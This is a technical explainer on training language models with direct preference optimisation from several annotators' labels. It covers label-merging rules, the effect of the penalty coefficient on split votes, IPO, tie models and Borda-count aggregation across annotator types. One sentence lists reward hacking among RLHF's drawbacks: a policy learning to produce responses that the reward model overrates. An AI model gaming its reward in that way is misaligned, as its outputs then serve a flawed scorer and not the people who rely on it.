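# Training language models with direct preference optimisation on labels from several annotators

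## Background: from annotators' choices to the training loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to make language models follow people's preferences. In RLHF, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which responses people like, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO adjusts the language model directly by applying the same formula to each recorded choice, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

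The direct preference optimisation loss takes one winner and one loser from each pair of responses. Annotators often disagree, so a developer who asks several of them about the same pair has to convert their answers into that form. The developer also chooses the penalty coefficient β, which controls how strongly the loss penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and therefore how far a split vote can shift it.

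### What annotators see and record

An annotator is a person who compares or rates model responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, in which the annotator holds a conversation with a model, receives two possible answers and picks one. The annotator can also add notes or rate the conversation as a whole. One prompt with two responses to compare is a preference pair, and one annotator's choice between them is a preference label. The label is relative, since both answers may be wrong and the chosen one need only be clearer, safer or less wrong than the other.

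Many interfaces also record how strongly the annotator prefers one response. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the annotator must choose a side. Much of this detail is discarded before training. Anthropic's researchers collected labels on an eight-point scale and then, as Lambert notes, reduced them to a binary signal for training. Ties are harder to handle because the standard DPO loss needs a winner. A developer can drop tied pairs or change the method. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) takes the second approach.

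Other annotators score each response separately, say from 1 to 5, and the developer builds the pairs afterwards. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose scores come from a language model, the highest-rated response to each prompt was paired with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. A language model that does an annotator's work is called a model judge, and most recent DPO training relies on one.

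Budget largely determines whether a pair gets one label or several. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over some six weeks, and expects the developer to throw out a good part of the early batches for poor quality. A budget of 30,000 labels buys 30,000 pairs with one label each, which covers more prompts, or 10,000 pairs with three, which shows where people disagree. Researchers who want repeated judgments may also have too few raters, as Rafailov and colleagues did in the human study for their paper, where they could not collect several judgments on every comparison.

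When a pair has several labels, the simplest summary is the vote share, the fraction of annotators who prefer a given response. With three annotators, the vote share can take only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so a small panel gives only a rough estimate of the vote share in a larger group.

### The policy, the reference policy and KL divergence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.02. The policy, π(y | x), is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

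The reference policy, π₀(y | x), is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Usually it has already learned to follow instructions from example answers. Training penalises the policy for departing from it, and the measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. A policy that moves to 80% and 20% has a KL divergence of 0.19 from the reference policy (with natural logarithms), and one that moves to 99% and 1% has a divergence of 0.64. Swapping the two distributions changes the result, so the divergence of the even split from the 80–20 split is 0.22. In preference training, the average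 is taken over the policy's own responses, so the penalty falls on text that the trained policy would produce but the reference policy would have been unlikely to produce.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A choice between two responses is an event, and a reward is a number. The Bradley–Terry model connects them. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, and chess ratings rest on essentially the same formula. Each response has a reward r, and the chance that an annotator prefers a to b depends on the difference between the two rewards:

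P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the annotator picks either one with a probability of 50%. If one response's reward is higher by one point, the probability of picking it is 73%, rising to 88% for two points and 95% for three. The model therefore allows for an annotator picking the response with the lower reward, but makes it less likely. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

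### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF. For each prompt, find the policy that maximises

(average reward of responses drawn from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

With β at zero, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response has the highest reward, however unlikely that response was under the starting model. A positive β penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. Lambert works through the short algebra line by line in *Lecture 6* of the course that goes with the textbook.

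Since the KL divergence is itself an average over responses drawn from π, both terms fit under one average, of r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log( π(y | x) / ( π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) )

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, which is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by e^(r/β). It is not quite one, because those products do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), repairs this, at the cost of a leftover term, log Z(x), that does not depend on π and so has no influence on which policy is best. What remains is a true KL divergence, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

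π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%. The third response has the highest reward but not the highest probability, because its reference probability was only 10%. With β = 0.5, the probabilities are 7%, 27% and 66%.

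For a real model nobody can compute Z(x). It is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of a hundred tokens. In RLHF, reinforcement learning approaches the optimum by trial and error instead. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implied reward of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less likely. In the example with β = 1, the implied rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is lower than the original reward by log Z(x), which is 0.77 here. Because this offset is the same for every response, the differences between the implied rewards equal the differences between the original rewards.

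Differences are all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction. The implied reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the margin, m, and the probability of the recorded choice is σ(m). The usual statistical recipe, maximum likelihood, then says to pick the policy under which the recorded choices are most probable. That amounts to minimising, on average over the dataset, the DPO loss:

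loss = −log σ(m), with m = β log( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) − β log( π(b | x) / π₀(b | x) )

for a pair in which the annotator chose a over b. Here π is the policy in training, although the algebra was about the optimal one. The swap is legitimate because every policy is optimal for some reward: Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, define the implied reward of a policy (they say "induced reward") as the reward for which that policy is optimal. Training the policy on the loss is thus the same as fitting a reward function to the labels.

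The loss takes little computation because it needs only the probabilities that the policy and its frozen copy assign to two existing texts. Training doesn't require generating new responses. The two models are normally identical at the start, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 at a margin of 2 and rises to 2.13 at a margin of −2.

### What the gradient does

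Training adjusts the policy in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. For one pair, a DPO step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is scaled by β times a weight, σ(−m), where m is the margin by which the policy's implied rewards favour the chosen response. The weight is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, 0.5 when the two are level, and about 0.95 when the rejected response leads by 3. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly by 3 therefore gets about twenty times the weight of a pair it ranks correctly by the same margin.

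This weighting is efficient when the labels are correct. But when an annotator mislabels a pair that the policy has correctly learned to rank the other way, that label gets close to the maximum weight, because the formula doesn't distinguish the policy's errors from the annotator's.

The loss depends only on the margin, which can grow even when the chosen responses become less likely. Lambert shows this in a training run of a small open model, Olmo 1B, where the probability of the chosen responses drifts down but that of the rejected responses falls faster. DPO also applies the KL penalty indirectly. A DPO run does not measure the divergence from the reference policy and correct for it, as some reinforcement learning set-ups do; the dataset and the value of β together determine where the policy should end up.

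### DPO beside reinforcement learning

RLHF uses the same labels and the same kind of loss, −log σ of a difference in rewards, to train a separate network, the reward model, which produces the rewards. The question of how to merge several annotators' labels therefore arises in both methods. In RLHF, but not in DPO, the developer then has the policy write new responses, scores them with the reward model and updates the policy, commonly with proximal policy optimisation, which needs another network to estimate how well the policy is doing. Liu and colleagues list the drawbacks of this procedure as heavy computation, instability and reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

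DPO avoids most of this machinery but learns only from the pairs in its dataset. Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open in the spring of 2023, and that it took them until about the autumn to find data and settings with which DPO worked well. It then spread quickly. Olmo 3, an open model released in November 2025, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, released the following month, both had a DPO stage in their training. Lambert thinks that DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to use methods that can produce better models. Researchers have proposed many variants of the DPO loss, but Lambert considers the choice among them far less important than the base model and the data.

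### Ways of merging several labels

Suppose three annotators compare responses a and b. The first two prefer a, and each rates it 4 out of 5 against 3 for b. The third prefers b, rating it 5 against 1 for a. The developer estimates from the annotators' earlier work that the first two give the correct label 60% of the time and the third 90%. The table lists the main ways to include their labels in the loss.

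| Merging rule | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Every label as its own row | Each preference label becomes a separate training example, contradictions included. | Two rows with a chosen, one with b chosen |
| Majority vote | The response with more votes becomes the chosen one, and the pair enters the dataset once. | One row, a chosen |
| Unanimous pairs only | The developer keeps a pair only if all its annotators agree. | No row |
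| Averaged ratings | The developer averages the ratings of each response, and the higher average wins. | One row, b chosen (3.7 against 3.0) |
| Vote share as soft label | The pair enters once, and the training target is the vote share instead of a single winner. | One row, target 0.67 for a |
| Weighting by annotator reliability | Labels count for more if they come from annotators who are more likely to be correct. | One row, target 0.20 for a |

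The same three people can thus move the model towards a, towards b or not at all. Majority vote and averaged ratings disagree because the third annotator feels more strongly than the other two, and only ratings record the strength of a preference. That is an advantage only if a 5 from one person means roughly the same as a 5 from another. Once a winner is settled, the standard loss does not depend on the size of the gap between the averages. Offset DPO, a variant Lambert describes, requires a larger margin when the preference is stronger.

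A soft label needs a small change to the loss. If v is the vote share of response a, and m is the margin with a in the place of the chosen response, then

loss = −v log σ(m) − (1 − v) log σ(−m)

With v = 1 this is the ordinary DPO loss. Summing the losses of separate rows gives the same expression multiplied by the number of labels, so the two rules differ only in how much weight each pair gets. A pair with nine labels has three times the weight of a pair with three when each label is a separate row, but the same weight when soft labels are used. Conservative DPO also softens the target, but without using the votes. It assumes that every label in the dataset has the same fixed probability of being flipped.

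The 0.20 in the last row of the table comes from assuming that one response really is better and that the annotators judge independently. If a is better, the chance of these three labels is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If b is better, it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. With no prior reason to favour either response, the probability that a is better is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.20. Assuming that one response really is better is reasonable for a question of arithmetic, but much less so for the tone of a condolence letter. Keeping only unanimous pairs avoids deciding who is right, but discards the pairs on which annotators disagree. Shirali and colleagues study a loss of this kind, which uses a pair only when annotators of every type agree on it.

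Reliability weighting is also the only rule in the table that requires the developer to know who gave which label. The developer must use that knowledge before training starts, because the loss has no variable for it. A row in a DPO dataset consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Liu and colleagues describe conventional DPO as assuming uniform preferences among annotators, and Shirali and colleagues make the same point about RLHF. Both methods assume that a single reward function represents the whole population. Suppose two groups of ten annotators label the same pair of responses, a and b, and each annotator labels the pair ten times. In the first group, every annotator picks response a seven times and response b three times. In the second, seven annotators pick response a every time and the other three pick response b every time. Both groups produce seventy rows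 with a as the chosen response and thirty with b, so DPO trains the same model on either.

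## Mathematics: how a split vote and the penalty coefficient set the model's odds

Suppose four annotators compare two responses, a and b, to the same prompt. Three prefer a and one prefers b, so a's vote share is p = 0.75. How far this vote moves the model depends on the merging rule and the penalty coefficient β. For a single pair in isolation, we can calculate the effect exactly with a little algebra.

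### Four rows or one soft label

If the developer enters each label as its own row, the losses of the four rows add up to

−3 log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = 4 × [ −0.75 log σ(m) − 0.25 log σ(−m) ]

where m is the margin of a over b. The expression in brackets is the loss for a single row with a soft label of 0.75. Multiplying a loss by four does not move its lowest point, so for this pair the two rules have the same optimum. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, write the loss for a whole dataset in this form, with each pair's term multiplied by the number of labels the pair received.

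The slope of the bracketed loss is σ(m) − 0.75. At the start of training m is zero and the slope is −0.25, so a training step raises the margin. The slope reaches zero when σ(m) = 0.75, where each of the three majority rows has a weight of 0.25 in the gradient and together they balance the dissenting row's weight of 0.75. The loss per label has then fallen from 0.69 to 0.56, the lowest any policy can reach on this pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares this with the ordinary loss, noting that the gradient vanishes with a soft label once the model's implied preference equals the label, but with a single winner only as that preference approaches 1.

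### The odds formula

The margin at which σ(m) = p is

m = log( p / (1 − p) )

which is log 3, or 1.10, in the example. It does not depend on β. The penalty coefficient matters when the margin is turned back into probabilities, because the margin is β times a difference of log-ratios:

β × [ log( π(a) / π(b) ) − log( π₀(a) / π₀(b) ) ] = log( p / (1 − p) )

Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the policy's odds between the two responses:

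π(a) / π(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove this for both DPO and RLHF in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, assuming that the vote share equals the true preference probability and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For a 3–1 vote, the multiplier is 3^(1/β).

| β | Multiplier on the reference odds | Probability of a, given a or b, if the reference odds are even |
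|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 99.998% |
| 0.01 | about 5 × 10^47 | practically 100% |

The policy reproduces the vote only at β = 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the odds of the vote to a power between 10 and 100. In the paper's example, an 80–20 split at β = 0.1 becomes 99.9999% for the majority's response. Close votes are safer because a 51–49 split at the same β multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and an even split leaves the reference policy's odds unchanged.

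Whether this exaggeration is a fault depends on why the fourth annotator disagreed. Suppose a is simply the better answer and each annotator independently gets such questions right 75% of the time. A 3–1 vote then makes it 90% likely that a is better, and a policy that still wrote b a quarter of the time would be reproducing the annotators' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that when disagreement is random error, overweighting the majority removes noise much as a majority vote does. But if a quarter of people really want b, the policy gives their preference almost no weight.

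They trace the exponent to the KL penalty, which does two jobs with one coefficient. It keeps the policy's responses likely under the reference policy, and it keeps the policy's probability spread out over many responses. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the second job its own coefficient, α, and the odds become

π(a) / π(b) = ( π₀(a) / π₀(b) )^(β/α) × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/α)

With α = 1, the vote is used unadjusted, whatever the value of β. In practice, the best results came with α between β and 1, because quality started to fall when α was high.

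The reference odds in the formula can matter more than the vote. Suppose a has 150 tokens and b has 100, and the reference policy gives every token a probability of 0.5. This makes b 2^50, or about 10^15, times more likely than a under the reference policy. Multiplying the odds of a by 59,049 still leaves b about 20 billion times more likely. At β = 0.1, a would become more likely than b only with a vote share above 97%. The formula gives the change in the relative likelihood of two particular texts, and the model might almost never write either of them.

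### Majority votes and single labels

Under majority vote, the loss for the pair is −log σ(m). Its slope, −σ(−m), is negative at every margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss and there is no finite optimum. A pair with only one label has the same loss, so it has no finite optimum either. Both cases set p = 1 in the odds formula, which makes the multiplier infinite for every positive β.

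Chen and colleagues warn against reading a single label in this way, since one person's choice does not show that everyone would choose the same. Small panels have the same problem to a lesser degree. If 75% of a large population prefers a, there is a 32% chance that four annotators drawn at random will all choose a. Nearly a third of such pairs would therefore have no finite optimum, even under a rule that keeps every vote.

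β still affects how quickly the policy moves. To multiply the odds by 59,049, the margin must reach 1.10 at β = 0.1 but 10.99 at β = 1. The gradient weight at that point is 0.25 in the first case and about 0.00002 in the second. A large β thus slows the policy down long before it gets so far, but it sets no point at which the policy would stop. What does stop it is the end of training, or the fact that the model's parameters also have to serve other pairs. Softening every label by an assumed error rate, as conservative DPO does, would restore a finite optimum.

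Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a stronger result for an idealised case in which no response appears in more than one pair, each pair has one label, and every response has its own parameter. For any β above zero, the loss approaches its minimum as the probability of the rejected responses goes to zero, provided the chosen responses keep some probability above zero, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to responses that no annotator saw. They regard this case as fairly close to practice, because most preference datasets have one or a few labels per pair and language models have far more parameters than the dataset has rows.

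A split vote removes the infinite target but not this second difficulty. The 3–1 vote fixes the ratio of a's probability to b's, but not their total. If the reference odds are even and β = 1, a policy that gives a and b probabilities of 75% and 25% has the same loss on this pair as one that gives them 0.0003% and 0.0001%.

### Identity preference optimisation

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), make DPO overfit labels that are unanimous or nearly so. Raising p, the preference for a response, from 50% to 60% multiplies its odds by 1.5. Raising it from 98% to 98.7% multiplies them by about the same amount, so the objective behind DPO and RLHF rewards the two improvements about equally. As p approaches 1, the log-odds grow without limit and the KL penalty has less and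 less effect. With few labels, this can happen even when people are divided, because a true preference of 80% can easily produce a handful of labels that all agree.

In their view, RLHF is less prone to this overfitting in practice. Unanimous labels imply infinite rewards there too, but developers regularise the reward model, so its rewards stay finite. These underfitted rewards keep the policy closer to the reference policy. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

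Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference probability itself in place of its log-odds. The policy maximises the average chance that its response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison distribution, minus β times the KL divergence. The optimum has the same exponential form as before, with a response's chance of winning in the place of its reward. Suppose the comparison response is equally likely to be a or b, and a response meeting itself counts as half a win. Then a wins with a chance of (0.5 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625 and b with a chance of 0.375. The difference is 0.25, or p − 0.5, and the target is

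log( π(a) / π(b) ) − log( π₀(a) / π₀(b) ) = (p − 0.5) / β

At β = 0.1 this is 2.5, where DPO's target for the same quantity is 10.99.

Training with IPO does not require the developer to know p. If h is the left-hand side of the last equation, the loss is (h − 1/(2β))² for a label that prefers a and (h + 1/(2β))² for a label that prefers b. At β = 0.1, 1/(2β) is 5, so the total loss for the example's three labels for a and one for b is 3(h − 5)² + (h + 5)², which is lowest at h = 2.5. Separate rows and a soft label therefore give the same result under IPO as well. The table gives the multiplier on the reference odds under both methods at β = 0.1.

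| Labels in the dataset | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two for a, two for b | 1 | 1 |
| Three for a, one for b | 59,049 | 12 |
| All for a, or one majority label | no finite value | 148 |

In a small experiment, Azar and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on three possible responses. Each of the three pairs had one label, and one response won both of its comparisons. DPO moved all the probability to that response at every value of the penalty coefficient they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the coefficient was large. All their experiments were of this kind, and they left tests on language models to later work.

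Because p − 0.5 can never exceed 0.5, IPO caps the multiplier at e^(0.5/β), and the cap is the same whether the label comes from one annotator or from a thousand who all agree. In the example with responses of 150 and 100 tokens, even a unanimous vote could not put response a ahead unless β were below about 0.014. The squared loss also pulls h back down if it rises above the target, even on pairs where everyone agrees and a larger gap would do no harm. Because IPO gives up the Bradley–Terry interpretation, the margin no longer estimates how likely an annotator is to choose a response.

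IPO can also produce large multipliers if β is low enough. For a 3–1 vote, its target is 4.4 times smaller than DPO's at the same β, but lowering β from 0.1 to 0.023 would bring the multiplier back to about 59,000. Whatever the value of β, the methods still differ on unanimous labels, for which IPO has a finite target set by β and DPO has none.

### Ties

To make room for tied labels, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* replaces the Bradley–Terry model with either of two older ones that assign a probability to a tie. The first, by Rao and Kupper (1967), assumes that annotators cannot perceive differences below some threshold. The chance that a wins becomes σ(m − log ν), the chance that b wins becomes σ(−m − log ν), and what remains is the chance of a tie. The second, by Davidson (1970), makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances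 of winning:

P(a wins) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−m) + 2ν e^(−m/2) )

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−m/2) × P(a wins)

In both models, ν determines how common ties are. The paper sets ν to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. The loss is the negative log probability of the annotator's reported outcome. Training on a win raises the winner's margin, as in DPO, and training on a tie moves the margin towards zero.

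One tie can change the optimum a great deal. Suppose three annotators choose a and the fourth reports a tie. If the developer drops the tie, three unanimous labels remain and DPO has no finite optimum. In Davidson's model with ν = 1, the tie counts as half a vote for each response, and the best margin is 2 log 7, or 3.9. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is still extremely large, but it is finite and β controls it. The absence of ties also affects the margin in Davidson's model. For the original 3–1 vote, the margin is 2.2, twice that of DPO, because evenly matched responses would be expected to produce some ties.

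*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reports experiments on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response as the winner, made the results worse but kept the policy closer to the reference policy. The odds formula suggests why, since a pair with p = 0.5 should keep its reference odds. Either of the two tie models kept the policy close to the reference without the loss in quality. On held-out translations at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO trained without ties gave tied pairs margins with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it strongly preferred one of two nearly equal texts. The standard deviation was 1.3 with the Rao–Kupper model and ties in the data. Annotators did not declare these ties. The translation ties were pairs with nearly equal scores from an automatic metric, and the summarisation ties were pairs to which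 an earlier DPO model gave the smallest margins. The results are therefore evidence about responses of similar quality, and only indirectly about split votes.

### Where the analysis stops

All of these optima depend on the policy being able to set the odds of each pair independently. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the odds of one pair also changes the odds of others. Gopalan and colleagues show what can go wrong with a policy that has three responses and one adjustable parameter, θ. The probabilities of the responses are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and their true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third, and they correctly favour the first. Training raises θ to fit them, which also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. With β = 1 and practically all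 labels on that one pair, the probabilities go from a third each to 67%, 9% and 24%. The average reward falls from 2 to about 1.8, even though every label is correct and there are plenty of them.

When several pairs share parameters, the factor of four that dropped out for a single pair becomes a weight, so the number of labels per pair can change the trained policy. If every pair has the same number of labels, training on separate rows is again equivalent to training on soft labels.

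Because the network shares parameters across pairs, single labels on many similar pairs can limit the margin much as several labels on one pair do. If thousands of pairs are so similar that the network cannot tell them apart, each has one label, and 75% of the labels favour the same kind of response, the network cannot fit each label separately. Its best margin is then 1.10, exactly as for the 3–1 vote. Majority voting still distorts the result. If four annotators with the same 75% preference label every pair, and the developer drops the 2–2 splits, 94% of the majority labels favour that kind of response. The best margin rises to 2.7, and the multiplier at β = 0.1 rises from 59,049 to about 4 × 10^11. Shared parameters limit the margin in this way only until the network begins to memorise individual pairs.

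Training usually stops well short of any of these optima. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) follow the common practice of training for a single epoch, one pass through the data. They give 0.1 as the typical β, but find that the best value depends on how far apart the two responses are. To measure the distance from the optimum, Chen and colleagues counted how often a model gives the majority's response the higher probability, and compared this with the odds formula's prediction. For Tulu 2 DPO, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicted 99% at the median of the β values they considered, and the actual figure was 42%. They also trained a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, on Anthropic's preference data. When its loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

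The multiplier of 59,049 is thus a poor forecast of what a 3–1 vote does to a real model in one epoch. It describes where the loss would take the policy if nothing else intervened. It also shows that, under DPO, the policy has a definite stopping point when the dissenting label is kept but not when only a single winner is recorded.

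## Mathematics: what pooled labels optimise when annotators want different things

For a single pair of responses, DPO can fit any split vote exactly, whatever the reason for the split. With three or more responses to the same prompt, one reward function can fit all the votes if the annotators share the same rewards and choose with some randomness, but usually not if they want different things.

### Why a mixture of types is not Bradley–Terry

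Shirali and colleagues divide annotators into types. Annotators of the same type have the same rewards, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose annotators of two equally common types compare responses a, b and c. The rewards for these responses are 6, 1 and 4 for type 1, and 3, 9 and 4 for type 2.

| Choice | Type 1 | Type 2 | Both types pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% |
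| a over c | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% |
| b over c | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference between their rewards. The log-odds of a over b must therefore equal the log-odds of a over c minus those of b over c. In the pooled column, that difference is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, so a should beat b in 55% of comparisons, but it wins 49.8%. No three rewards reproduce the pooled column, although each type's own column can be fitted perfectly.

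This happens because the logistic function is nonlinear, so averaging the types' choice probabilities does not generally give the probability that corresponds to their average reward difference. DPO fits one reward function to the pooled labels, so the fit is a compromise between the pairs.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this compromise is for reward models, and Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO. For one pair, the slope of the loss is σ(m) − p, the model's predicted vote share minus the actual one. When a response y meets many alternatives y′, these slopes must cancel out on average at the optimum. With r as the implied reward, that means

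average over y′ of σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y, its average chance of beating an alternative drawn from the dataset. (Comparing a response with itself counts as half a win.) The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implied reward.

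If the three responses in the example are equally common in the dataset, their Borda counts are 0.524 for a, 0.507 for b and 0.468 for c. Their average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4. DPO ranks a first, but b has the highest average reward.

The penalty coefficient does not affect this ranking, so changing it would not put b first. Switching to IPO would not put b first either, because IPO's objective, the chance of beating a comparison response, is the Borda count itself.

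Random error alone does not necessarily cause problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average reward rank responses in the same order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. The orders can differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the two orders can differ even when most people prefer the response with the higher average reward in every pair.

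Like the odds formula, the theorem assumes a policy that can set the probability of each response freely. It also assumes unlimited labels, but real training has only a sparse sample, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out. Many DPO datasets have only two responses per prompt, in which case Borda count and vote share give the same order. The theorem applies to such data more loosely, through generalisation across prompts. For example, if the network learns from thousands of prompts how people feel about short, medium and long answers, those three kinds of answer serve as the alternatives.

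### The summary that suits no one best

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the result with three equally common types who want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Between medium and short, types A and C each choose medium 73% of the time and type B chooses it 5% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. Type B's preference is three times as strong as that of A or C, but it moves the choice probability only about twice as far from 50%, so the two mild preferences together slightly outweigh the strong one. The same happens between medium and long, so medium has the highest Borda count despite having the lowest average reward.

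The difference in Borda count is tiny, and the margin of medium over short is only 0.013. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each length a third, DPO therefore moves medium only to 36% and the other two to 32%. A policy trained on the average reward would give medium 2% and the others 49% each, so DPO's error here is mostly that it fails to reduce medium's probability. If every reward were twice as large, annotators would choose more consistently, and medium would beat short 59% of the time. DPO would then give medium about 95%.

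A second example from the paper has only two responses. 90% of annotators slightly prefer the second, giving it a reward of 1 and the first 0.5. The other 10% find the second offensive and give it −10, and they also give the first 0.5. The first response has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1, but the second wins 56% of the votes. At β = 0.1, training on these votes multiplies the odds of the offensive response by 11.

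### How the dataset's mix of responses changes the ranking

A response's Borda count depends on the mix of alternatives it is compared with. In the example with rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for one type and 3, 9 and 4 for the other, b narrowly beats a in direct comparison, but a does better than b against c. If a and b are equally common in the dataset, b has the higher Borda count when c makes up 2% of the responses, but a has the higher count when c makes up 4%. The order changes even though annotators' preferences stay the same and neither type likes c best. More labels do not help, because with unlimited data the ranking still follows the Borda count for the dataset's mix. The average reward is higher for b than for a whatever the mix.

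The ranking also depends on how consistently the annotators choose. When all three responses are equally common, a ranks first. If all the reward differences were halved, both types of annotator would choose more randomly, and b would overtake a.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often the mix of alternatives could matter for real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center. They grouped respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's rewards from how often it chose each answer. Changing how often each answer appears as an alternative, while keeping every answer in the mix, could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of the 306, it was enough to start from an even mix and move less than 23 percentage points of probability from some answers to others (a total variation distance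 below 0.23).

One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With an even mix of groups, Borda count ranks "not too likely" first, although every group ranks it second or third. The average reward is highest for "not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans. Shifting the mix by 0.2 changes Borda count's top answer.

The test used multiple-choice answers, and the rewards came from a model of how people choose among options. It shows that ordinary political disagreement is large enough to produce the effect, but not how often the effect occurs among a language model's responses. On most questions, Borda count and average reward agreed. Shirali and colleagues suggest this is because the groups often gave very similar answers.

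### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

No other loss can reliably recover the average reward from the same anonymous labels. Suppose 80% of annotators choose a over b 62% of the time, and the other 20% choose a only 2% of the time. The vote share of a is 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.50. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the large group's reward for a is 0.49 higher than for b, and the small group's is 3.89 lower, so the average reward is 0.39 higher for b. If a and b are swapped for everyone, the vote share is still 50%, but the average reward is 0.39 higher for a. Both populations produce the same distribution of labels, so an algorithm that sees only the labels must give the same answer for both, and it will be wrong for at least one.

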